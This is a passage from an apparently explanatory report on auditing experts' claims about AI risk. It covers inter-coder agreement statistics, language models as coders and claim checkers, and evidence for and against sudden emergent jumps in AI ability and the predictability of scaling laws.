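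The codebook has to specify how much evidence a claim needs to count as supported. In the data that Ai and colleagues used, one kind of biological claim counted as supported if it had at least two supporting publications, and another if at least five papers agreed. Five would be too many for a fast-moving question about AI. Any number is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing one beforehand stops auditors from demanding more evidence for claims they dislike.

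Finally, a second coder repeats the work from the original text without seeing the first coder's verdicts or the respondent's risk estimate. A coder who knows that the writer gave a 40% chance of catastrophe may read an ambiguous sentence as alarmist, or look harder for evidence against it. Respondents often repeat their estimates in their comments, so a third person has to remove them first. Even then, the coder can tell which way the writer leans from comments like the invented expert's last sentence. Shuffling individual claims from many respondents together before coders assign verdicts would hide these leanings better.

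### Measuring agreement between coders

Inter-coder agreement is how far independent coders assign the same text to the same category. The simplest measure is a percentage, but two people who guessed would agree on some claims. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of claims on which the coders agree. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each used every verdict as often as before but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

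Suppose two coders judge 100 claims:

| | Coder B: supported | Coder B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: supported | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: not supported | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 claims, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each coder calls 70% of claims supported. By chance, both would say "supported" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the claims and "not supported" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

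Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the coders had agreed on 78 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and split the other 20 as before, they would still have agreed on 80%. But chance agreement would have risen to 0.79 and kappa would have fallen to 0.05. An audit in which most claims are supported could easily produce figures like these, so its report should include the full table along with kappa.

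Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the coders' verdicts and dealt them out at random. In the first example, Dₒ is 0.20. The pool holds 140 "supported" and 60 "not supported" verdicts, which makes Dₑ about 0.42 and alpha about 0.53. For two coders and two verdicts, alpha adds little to kappa. Its advantages are that it works with any number of coders, tolerates missing verdicts and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. A split between "supported" and "contradicted" is surely worse than one between "supported" and "contested".

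Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, use the conventional thresholds for alpha, under which coding is reliable at 0.80 or above, tentative from 0.67 up to 0.80, and unreliable below 0.67. The coders in the example would therefore have to clarify their codebook and try again on new claims, which often raises agreement. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences contained factual claims, alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final coding, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

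But coders can agree and still be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three trained people and five language models applied a 72-item codebook to messages teachers had sent to an AI tool. Because a message could have several codes, the researchers measured overlap, the number of codes that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. Average overlap was 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between humans and models. The same measure would suit the first stage of an audit, where two coders may extract different claims.

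Liu and colleagues showed an education expert 855 pairs of codings without revealing who had produced them. When a human was paired with a model and the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human's coding 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This result does not support the conclusion most researchers would draw from the earlier evidence, that the models were worse. For one code, covering English-language skills, the humans agreed with one another fairly well, but the expert endorsed only 30% of their disputed uses of it, compared with 61% of the models'. The humans had trained together for three rounds and seem to have learned the same overly narrow reading. However, only one expert judged the codings, and another might have sided with the humans.

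### Language models as coders

LEAP's first three waves alone produced about 5,000 expert rationales. That is more than a small team can break into separate claims by hand, so it is very tempting to use language models.

When the categories are clear, the best models code text about as consistently as people. Marston and colleagues tested 46 model configurations on 150 interview transcripts, each of which needed one label for the speaker's main unmet need. Thirty-two reached an agreement (alpha) of at least 0.80 with the human standard. The best scored 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two human coders, but the worst scored 0.17. Letting a model reason before answering made a large difference, raising Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.61 to 0.82. However, the transcripts were written by a language model, and several of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that has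 built AI text coding into its software.

Language models did worse in other tests. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, Hila and Hauser (2025) had ChatGPT sort case summaries using an established codebook of policy topics. Their best prompting method gave a kappa of 0.74, but the model got more than a fifth of the summaries wrong. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models on 20 collections of human-labelled text, images, audio and video. A model was good enough to replace a human coder in 35% of 201 pairings of model and collection, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model was good enough depended mainly on the task.

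Language models may be quite good at recognising the reasons people state. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), people chose between monetary lotteries and described their thinking, and a model identified which predefined reasons each person had given. These reasons matched the people's choices in 95% of trials. But a lottery choice involves a few numbers that everyone can see, while an expert's probability of catastrophe may depend on years of reading that is missing from their comment.

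Even a modest rate of labeling errors can make an audit's conclusions wrong. An audit might, for example, compare how often pessimists and optimists make contradicted claims. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses of roughly this kind, using labels from 18 models. Labels from the most capable models they tried led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and missed real differences were more common than false ones. The models available in late 2026 are better, but the study found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. It also found that a researcher who wanted a "significant" effect could have produced one for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

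### Language models as claim checkers

How well a model checks a scientific claim depends greatly on how much work people have done for it first. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in which systems checked claims against a single table or figure. Most claims appeared twice, once with the real evidence and once with a slightly altered copy, so a system only had to decide which version fitted better. The entry correctly labelled both members of about 98% of the test pairs. Using the pairing raised its score on practice data from 72% to 94%, but claims in survey comments don't come in such pairs.

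Scores are much lower when a system has to find the literature itself. Ai and colleagues' system agreed with the expert databases on 80% of claims about how proteins regulate one another but only 52% of claims about unstable atomic nuclei. OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex, running on the same Claude model, agreed on 86% of the protein claims and 19% of the nuclear claims. It declined to answer most of the nuclear claims, which counted as misses. Ai and colleagues had made the nuclear set harder by removing claims that a model could answer from memory.

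Experts sometimes cite a real study for something it doesn't show, and models often miss this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested three models on 84 false claims from an existing dataset, each citing genuine research. They gave the models either the full studies or the relevant passages. Under the best conditions for each model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B labelled 77% of the claims incorrect, OpenAI's GPT-5 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 45%. When GPT-5 had the full studies, more detailed instructions raised its rate from 33% to 75%. With those instructions, Claude's verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is right. Because every claim was false, the results don't show how often these models would reject true ones.

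The direction of a checker's errors matters as much as their number, because an overly cautious checker would make an audit report too many uncheckable claims, while a lenient one would make experts look better informed than they are. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares three openly available models, all well behind the best. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of supported claims, while Mistral labelled 57 of 152 contradicted claims as supported. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), excessive caution accounted for 41% of one checker's errors on scientific claims, because the checker required every component of a claim to be stated explicitly.

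### Testing a model on a human-coded sample

Because a model's performance varies so much from task to task, auditors have to test it on their own material. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Auditors should test the model on different claims from those used to improve the prompt. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) used the same five transcripts to choose its prompts and to measure agreement, and for that reason describes its figures as not confirmatory.

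The test used by Omar and colleagues often needs only about 100 claims, according to them, provided that at least three people have coded each one. A program draws a random sample of the claims, allowing repeats, takes three human codes for each claim and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three codes with the model's and recalculates alpha. After many repetitions, the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than a set margin, normally 10%, in at least 95% of the samples. Different people can code different claims. An earlier version, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to code every claim, and compared the model with each of them in turn. Neither version can detect a mistake that the model shares with the humans.

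A simple random sample may contain very few contradicted claims, which are the ones an audit most needs to get right. The human check in *LLMpedia* therefore included 33 claims for each of the checker's three verdicts. Reviewers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts and 82% of its "refuted" ones, but in a second test, agreement on "refuted" verdicts was only 70%.

When contradicted claims are rare, a large share of the claims a model flags can also be false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are contradicted, and a model finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It will flag 40 claims correctly and 38 incorrectly. A person should therefore check every claim that a model marks as contradicted before anyone publishes it as an expert's error. The auditors should also compare the model's error rates for rationales with high and low risk estimates, since a difference between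 them could bias the comparison even if the model's overall accuracy were excellent.

### When the auditor has views too

Anyone who knows enough to audit claims about AI risk probably has an opinion about it, which can affect which missing premise they supply, how long they search for evidence and which studies they consider good enough to count. Braun and Clarke would say that no procedure can remove this influence, because researchers always select and interpret. A firm verdict also means taking a side when the literature is divided, as it is over whether AI abilities really appear suddenly.

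The verdict "contested" lets auditors report a disagreement without settling it, but they still have to decide how much dissent is enough. One weak paper against twenty good ones shouldn't make a claim contested, but one paper that is better than all twenty perhaps should. An auditor may also choose "contested" to avoid finding fault with an ally. Reporting how often each auditor used the verdict for alarming claims and for reassuring ones would make that habit visible.

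A stronger safeguard is to have two auditors with opposed views, one worried about AI and one sceptical, code the same claims separately and publish both verdicts where they still differ. If both find a claim wrong, that is hard to attribute to either one's politics. The evidence that this would work is indirect. Liu and colleagues' coders shared a bias that only an outsider noticed, which is a reason to avoid coders who have all learned to see things the same way. But people who disagree about the size of the risk may still share other assumptions, such as trust in the same benchmark, which neither would notice. Determined opponents might also disagree on so many claims that the audit reaches few conclusions.

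Auditors can also publish their codings, including the bracketed premises, the search records and both coders' original verdicts. Respondents could then say if they were misread, and other researchers could redo the parts they doubt. Baumann and colleagues warn that a manipulated analysis is almost impossible to tell from an honest one afterwards, so auditors should publish the codebook and search rule before coding starts. Even then, the people most likely to recheck an audit are those who dislike its results, so a mistake may go uncorrected if everyone likes the result.

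Publishing the codings would show where auditors used judgement, but they would still need to use it. If two auditors disagree about whether a benchmark measures anything important, they will give different verdicts on every claim that depends on it. Adding a third auditor would produce a majority without resolving the disagreement.

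## Are sudden jumps in AI ability real or produced by the scoring?

Experts cite the claim that AI abilities appear suddenly as a reason for worry, and researchers have tested it directly, so it is a good test case for an audit. Its best-known form is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near random guessing and then rises steeply once models pass a certain size.

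Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier work. For each, they listed the scale at which the ability appeared, including the number of arithmetic operations in the model's training:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
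| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling apart two senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some of the rises were very steep. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites other early research on three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

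The Word in Context test shows why sudden jumps in ability worried people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed without the design change they had proposed, apparently just because it was larger, so GPT-3's failure did not reflect a limit of that kind of model.

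From such cases, Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them. If every small model scores at chance, a line drawn through their scores will stay at chance and miss any later jump, but some other measurement might still help predict it.

On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. They also raised the possibility that all-or-nothing scoring hides steady progress. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where a model only has to choose from a list of options.

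### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the scoring explanation into a mathematical model. They started from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that for a model with N parameters

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that a larger N gives a smaller loss. For a correct token with probability p, the loss is −log p, so

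p = exp(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the metric gives credit only if the model gets all of them right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, it has to succeed L times in a row, and

exact-match accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L.

A metric that counts wrong tokens behaves quite differently, because the expected number of errors is only about L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give:

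| Probability of each token being right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, but its accuracy increases by only 11 percentage points. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, accuracy increases by 49 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would think that nothing much had happened until the model suddenly learned the task. (Errors on different tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so p^L is an approximation.)

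A similar effect can occur in multiple-choice tests, which answers part of Wei and colleagues' objection. A model usually gets one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps, but if it happens at very different sizes, the average rises gradually.

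Small test sets can make the jump look sharper. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right answers about one ten-token question in 1,000 correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to have no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual improvement between those two would look like a sudden jump.

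### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct an answer, and performance improved much more smoothly. Because the outputs were identical, only the metric could explain the difference. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

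Berti and colleagues doubt the scoring explanation. They point out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% can look unremarkable. They are right about the axis, but the scoring explanation predicts that a steady improvement in p will produce a steep rise in accuracy. Their more serious objection is to the metric. Token edit distance measures how much an answer resembles the right one, which isn't the same as how well the model can add. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000.

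Schaeffer and colleagues checked how researchers had scored each ability on an existing list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. This fits their explanation that the scoring produces the jumps, but the evidence would be stronger if they had compared that figure with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics. If almost all results use them, almost every ability will appear under them, whether it is sudden or not.

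The 92% is not the share of jumps that disappeared under another metric, although Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) seem to read it that way in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* when they describe the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues did rescore some BIG-Bench tasks for one family of models, Google's LaMDA, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer. But according to Berti and colleagues, they rescored only three tasks.

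Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, which were not known for sudden progress. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

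These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump on Wei and colleagues' list. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and that language models might still have real ones.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes using a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, to rescore any ability that jumps under all-or-nothing scoring. If that measure jumps too, the scoring didn't cause the jump. Several research groups have reported results of roughly this kind, mostly with small models.

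Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at intervals on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

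For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also used two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score did improve somewhat earlier, but it was still no better than the 0.75 that a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter:

(1 − 1/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

However, Du and colleagues found that once models had passed the threshold, their scores climbed gradually as loss fell. The flat part of the curve before the threshold contradicts the idea that every ability improves steadily from the smallest models upwards, and it doesn't show when scores will start to rise. But this pattern is not evidence that abilities arrive all at once. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to models trained in the same way, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers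 divide it into tokens.

Zhao and colleagues studied the role of chance. Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Because training is expensive, researchers typically train only one model of each size, so they don't see how results vary with the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to do addition, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not.

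As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another laboratory could find that it emerges at the second. Both would see a real jump in the models they trained, but the size at which it happened would depend partly on luck.

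Zhao and colleagues still saw the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They also found a minimum size below which no run succeeded. Successful runs appeared quite abruptly at that size, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

They got a similar split with a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers at random and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others scored 25% or more. This was a modest ability, since guessing would achieve 25% and the copies near zero had mainly failed to learn the answer format. But learning the format probably doesn't explain Du and colleagues' threshold, because scores improved from the start on one of their reading tests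 that used much the same multiple-choice format as the exam questions.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment in training when an ability appears. They used copies of Pythia models saved during training, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability the models gave to the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models.

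Here the answer was a single token, so L is 1 and p^L is p. The scoring could still make steady progress look sudden, because p depends exponentially on loss. If loss falls steadily from 5 to 0.5, p rises from under 1% to 61%, with most of the rise near the end. But when Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, the loss itself stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply.

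Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. These models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. The jump in the number task coincided with certain heads learning to find the earlier copy of the sequence. When they imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump on the model from just before it, they recovered most of the ability. This is much stronger evidence of a real change than a graph of scores, but the largest of these models was about 400 times smaller than GPT-3.

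Two other studies suggest the same. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and others in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies, even when the researchers measured it by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

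The main recent evidence for gradual change comes from a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues also describe. Sun and Wang analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. This helps correct conclusions drawn from a few famous models. But if different kinds of model improve suddenly at different sizes, pooling thousands of them will make the improvement look gradual.

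The same kind of averaging could explain how loss falls smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. Training loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, the average will still fall smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a theory of this kind by Michaud and colleagues and call for more research on it. Whether or not the theory is right, a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that every ability improves smoothly.

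### When only complete success counts

A jump may still matter even if it disappears under partial credit. Someone using an AI system for a harmful ten-step task may need all ten steps to work, and nine correct steps could be worthless. In that case, exact match is the right metric and p^L describes the danger. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

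The effect is larger for longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. An improvement that looks minor on a test of single steps could therefore make a previously useless system dangerous.

Real tasks are rarely this strict, because people can correct mistakes and try again. A model with p = 0.8 completes a ten-step task on only 11% of attempts, but in 20 independent attempts it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With p = 0.5, that chance is only 2%. Retries lower the per-step reliability a model needs to be useful, but it can still go from nearly useless to nearly dependable over a fairly narrow range of p. Retries help only if the user can recognise a success, which is easy for a program that has to run and much harder for a chemical recipe.

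### Four meanings of "emergence"

An auditor has to set aside unrelated uses of the word "emergence" before checking a claim about it. "Emergent misalignment" refers to broad harmful behaviour in a model after developers train it further on something narrow. It concerns behaviour spreading from one subject to others, not ability growing with scale, so neither Wei and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues provide evidence for or against it.

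Some researchers also use "emergence" to mean that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes using the term only when the parts of a system jointly carry information that none carries alone. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that language models are emergent in much the same sense as complex systems in physics and biology. Either paper could be right even if every ability improved gradually.

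That leaves four claims that an expert could be making about the growth of AI abilities:

| Meaning | Example | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in the score | Exam scores stayed at chance, then rose steeply | Supported for particular models, benchmarks and metrics |
| A jump in the underlying quantity | The model itself changes abruptly as it grows | Contested |
| Unpredictability in advance | Nobody can foresee which abilities will appear | Contested |
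| A practical threshold | A small gain in reliability makes a model dangerous | Supported for tasks in which every step must succeed; otherwise not checkable until someone specifies the task |

A jump in the score is the easiest of these to check, because Wei and colleagues documented many examples and their critics accept that the scores rose steeply. Such jumps are not a general rule, since scores on most of Du and colleagues' tasks rose steadily throughout.

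Whether the underlying quantity jumps is contested because the answer varies with the ability and the model. The studies by Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues provide evidence of sudden change in small models. For larger models, the best direct evidence is still GPT-3's arithmetic, which improved fairly smoothly when answers were given partial credit. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how much the results vary, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will. But a rationale that attributes every jump to scoring should be rated "contradicted".

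Berti and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump persists under a different metric and under a different prompt, appears when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately, and has an identifiable mechanism inside the model. Few of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed have been through all these checks.

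An expert's claim that jumps in ability are unpredictable is supported, almost by definition, if it means only that they can't be extrapolated from scores that are still at chance. The claim that no method can predict them goes well beyond Wei and colleagues' evidence, because loss and partial-credit scores can improve before accuracy does. Researchers have used such measures to forecast task scores with some success but also some clear failures, so this broader claim remains contested.

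Experts who write that "emergence is unpredictable" overstate what Wei and colleagues found, which will tend to push their risk estimates up, while those who write that "emergence was debunked" overstate Schaeffer and colleagues' findings and will tend to give lower estimates. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gave the second error some encouragement when it reported Schaeffer as saying that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Anyone who read Schaeffer and colleagues' paper in 2023 could have seen that it made no such general claim, and Du and colleagues' contrary evidence has been available since March 2024.

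## How well can AI progress be predicted from scale?

Engineers want to know what a larger model will achieve before they pay to train it, so they fit formulas to smaller models and extrapolate. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard version in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

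loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The exponents determine how quickly the extra losses shrink as N and D grow. With α at 0.34, making a model ten times as large divides the extra loss from limited size by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

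Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With ten times the computing power, it can multiply both numbers by the square root of ten, which is close to the best split under this law:

| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 |
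| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.109 | 0.204 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2,000 billion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.13, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 11.8% to 13.5%. The second lowers the loss by only 0.09. Each removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E, so diminishing returns are part of the law and don't show that it has stopped working.

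The law can hold over a very wide range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. However, the constants apply only to one training text, one way of dividing it into tokens and one training method, and even then they are uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's graphs. With their constants, the first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.11.

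### From loss to a graded answer

The formula doesn't indicate what a model with a loss of 2.00 can do that a model with a loss of 2.13 can't. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears in multiple-choice tests. They tested five families of models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed the computing power used in training, and they repeated this at every step of the grading:

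1. Take the model's loss on the correct answer to that one question, which is −log p.
2. Convert the loss into p, the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written.
3. Divide p by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Give one point if the correct answer has the largest share, and zero otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the loss from step 1 had a correlation stronger than 0.75 with computing power on about 90% of questions. Converting the loss into a probability didn't change the rank correlations, because the models stayed in the same order. After step 3, only 40% of questions still had a correlation that strong, and grading in step 4 lowered the share further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

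Most of the loss of predictability therefore happens when the wrong answers enter the calculation. In an invented example, a small and a large model give these probabilities:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Option A (correct) | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Option B | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Option C | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Option D | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

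The large model gives the correct answer three times the probability that the small one does, but it loses the point because the probability of option B has risen even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as computing power increases. But even when the right answers to different questions have the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out over a test, since each point depends on the most probable wrong answer to that question.

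The Brier score followed computing power more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the correct answer's share in step 3, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore remove a sudden jump in scores without making them easy to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately enough.

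### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

A downstream task is one that people care about, such as answering exam questions, as opposed to predicting the next word. The simplest way to forecast a downstream score is to ignore the intermediate steps and fit a curve such as

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b,

where a, b and c are constants estimated from smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, closely followed a curve of this kind. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

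Other choices by researchers also affected the result. On a reading comprehension test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when loss was measured on web pages, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, apparently because of differences in details such as the number of answer options.

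The 39% figure doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities appear suddenly, because noisy or flat scores are also hard to forecast. The 46 tasks all come from one study, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulties. Gadre and colleagues had reported that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. Such averages help forecast general progress, but an expert worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

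Loss is still a good guide to ability among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which such models had the same abilities when they had the same loss, whatever their size or design. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' results. If an ability always appears at a loss of 2.2, for example, loss determines whether a model has it, but a curve fitted only to models with higher losses will miss it. Berti and colleagues add that the connection between loss and ability can disappear on material unlike the training text.

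Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed "observational" scaling laws, which make predictions from existing models without training new ones. They reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying measures of ability, and found that these rose smoothly with computing power within each family of models. They could then use weaker models to predict some apparently sudden jumps in ability, and could also predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require it to act as an agent. The method assumes that different abilities will keep rising together, which is least certain for an ability that no existing model has.

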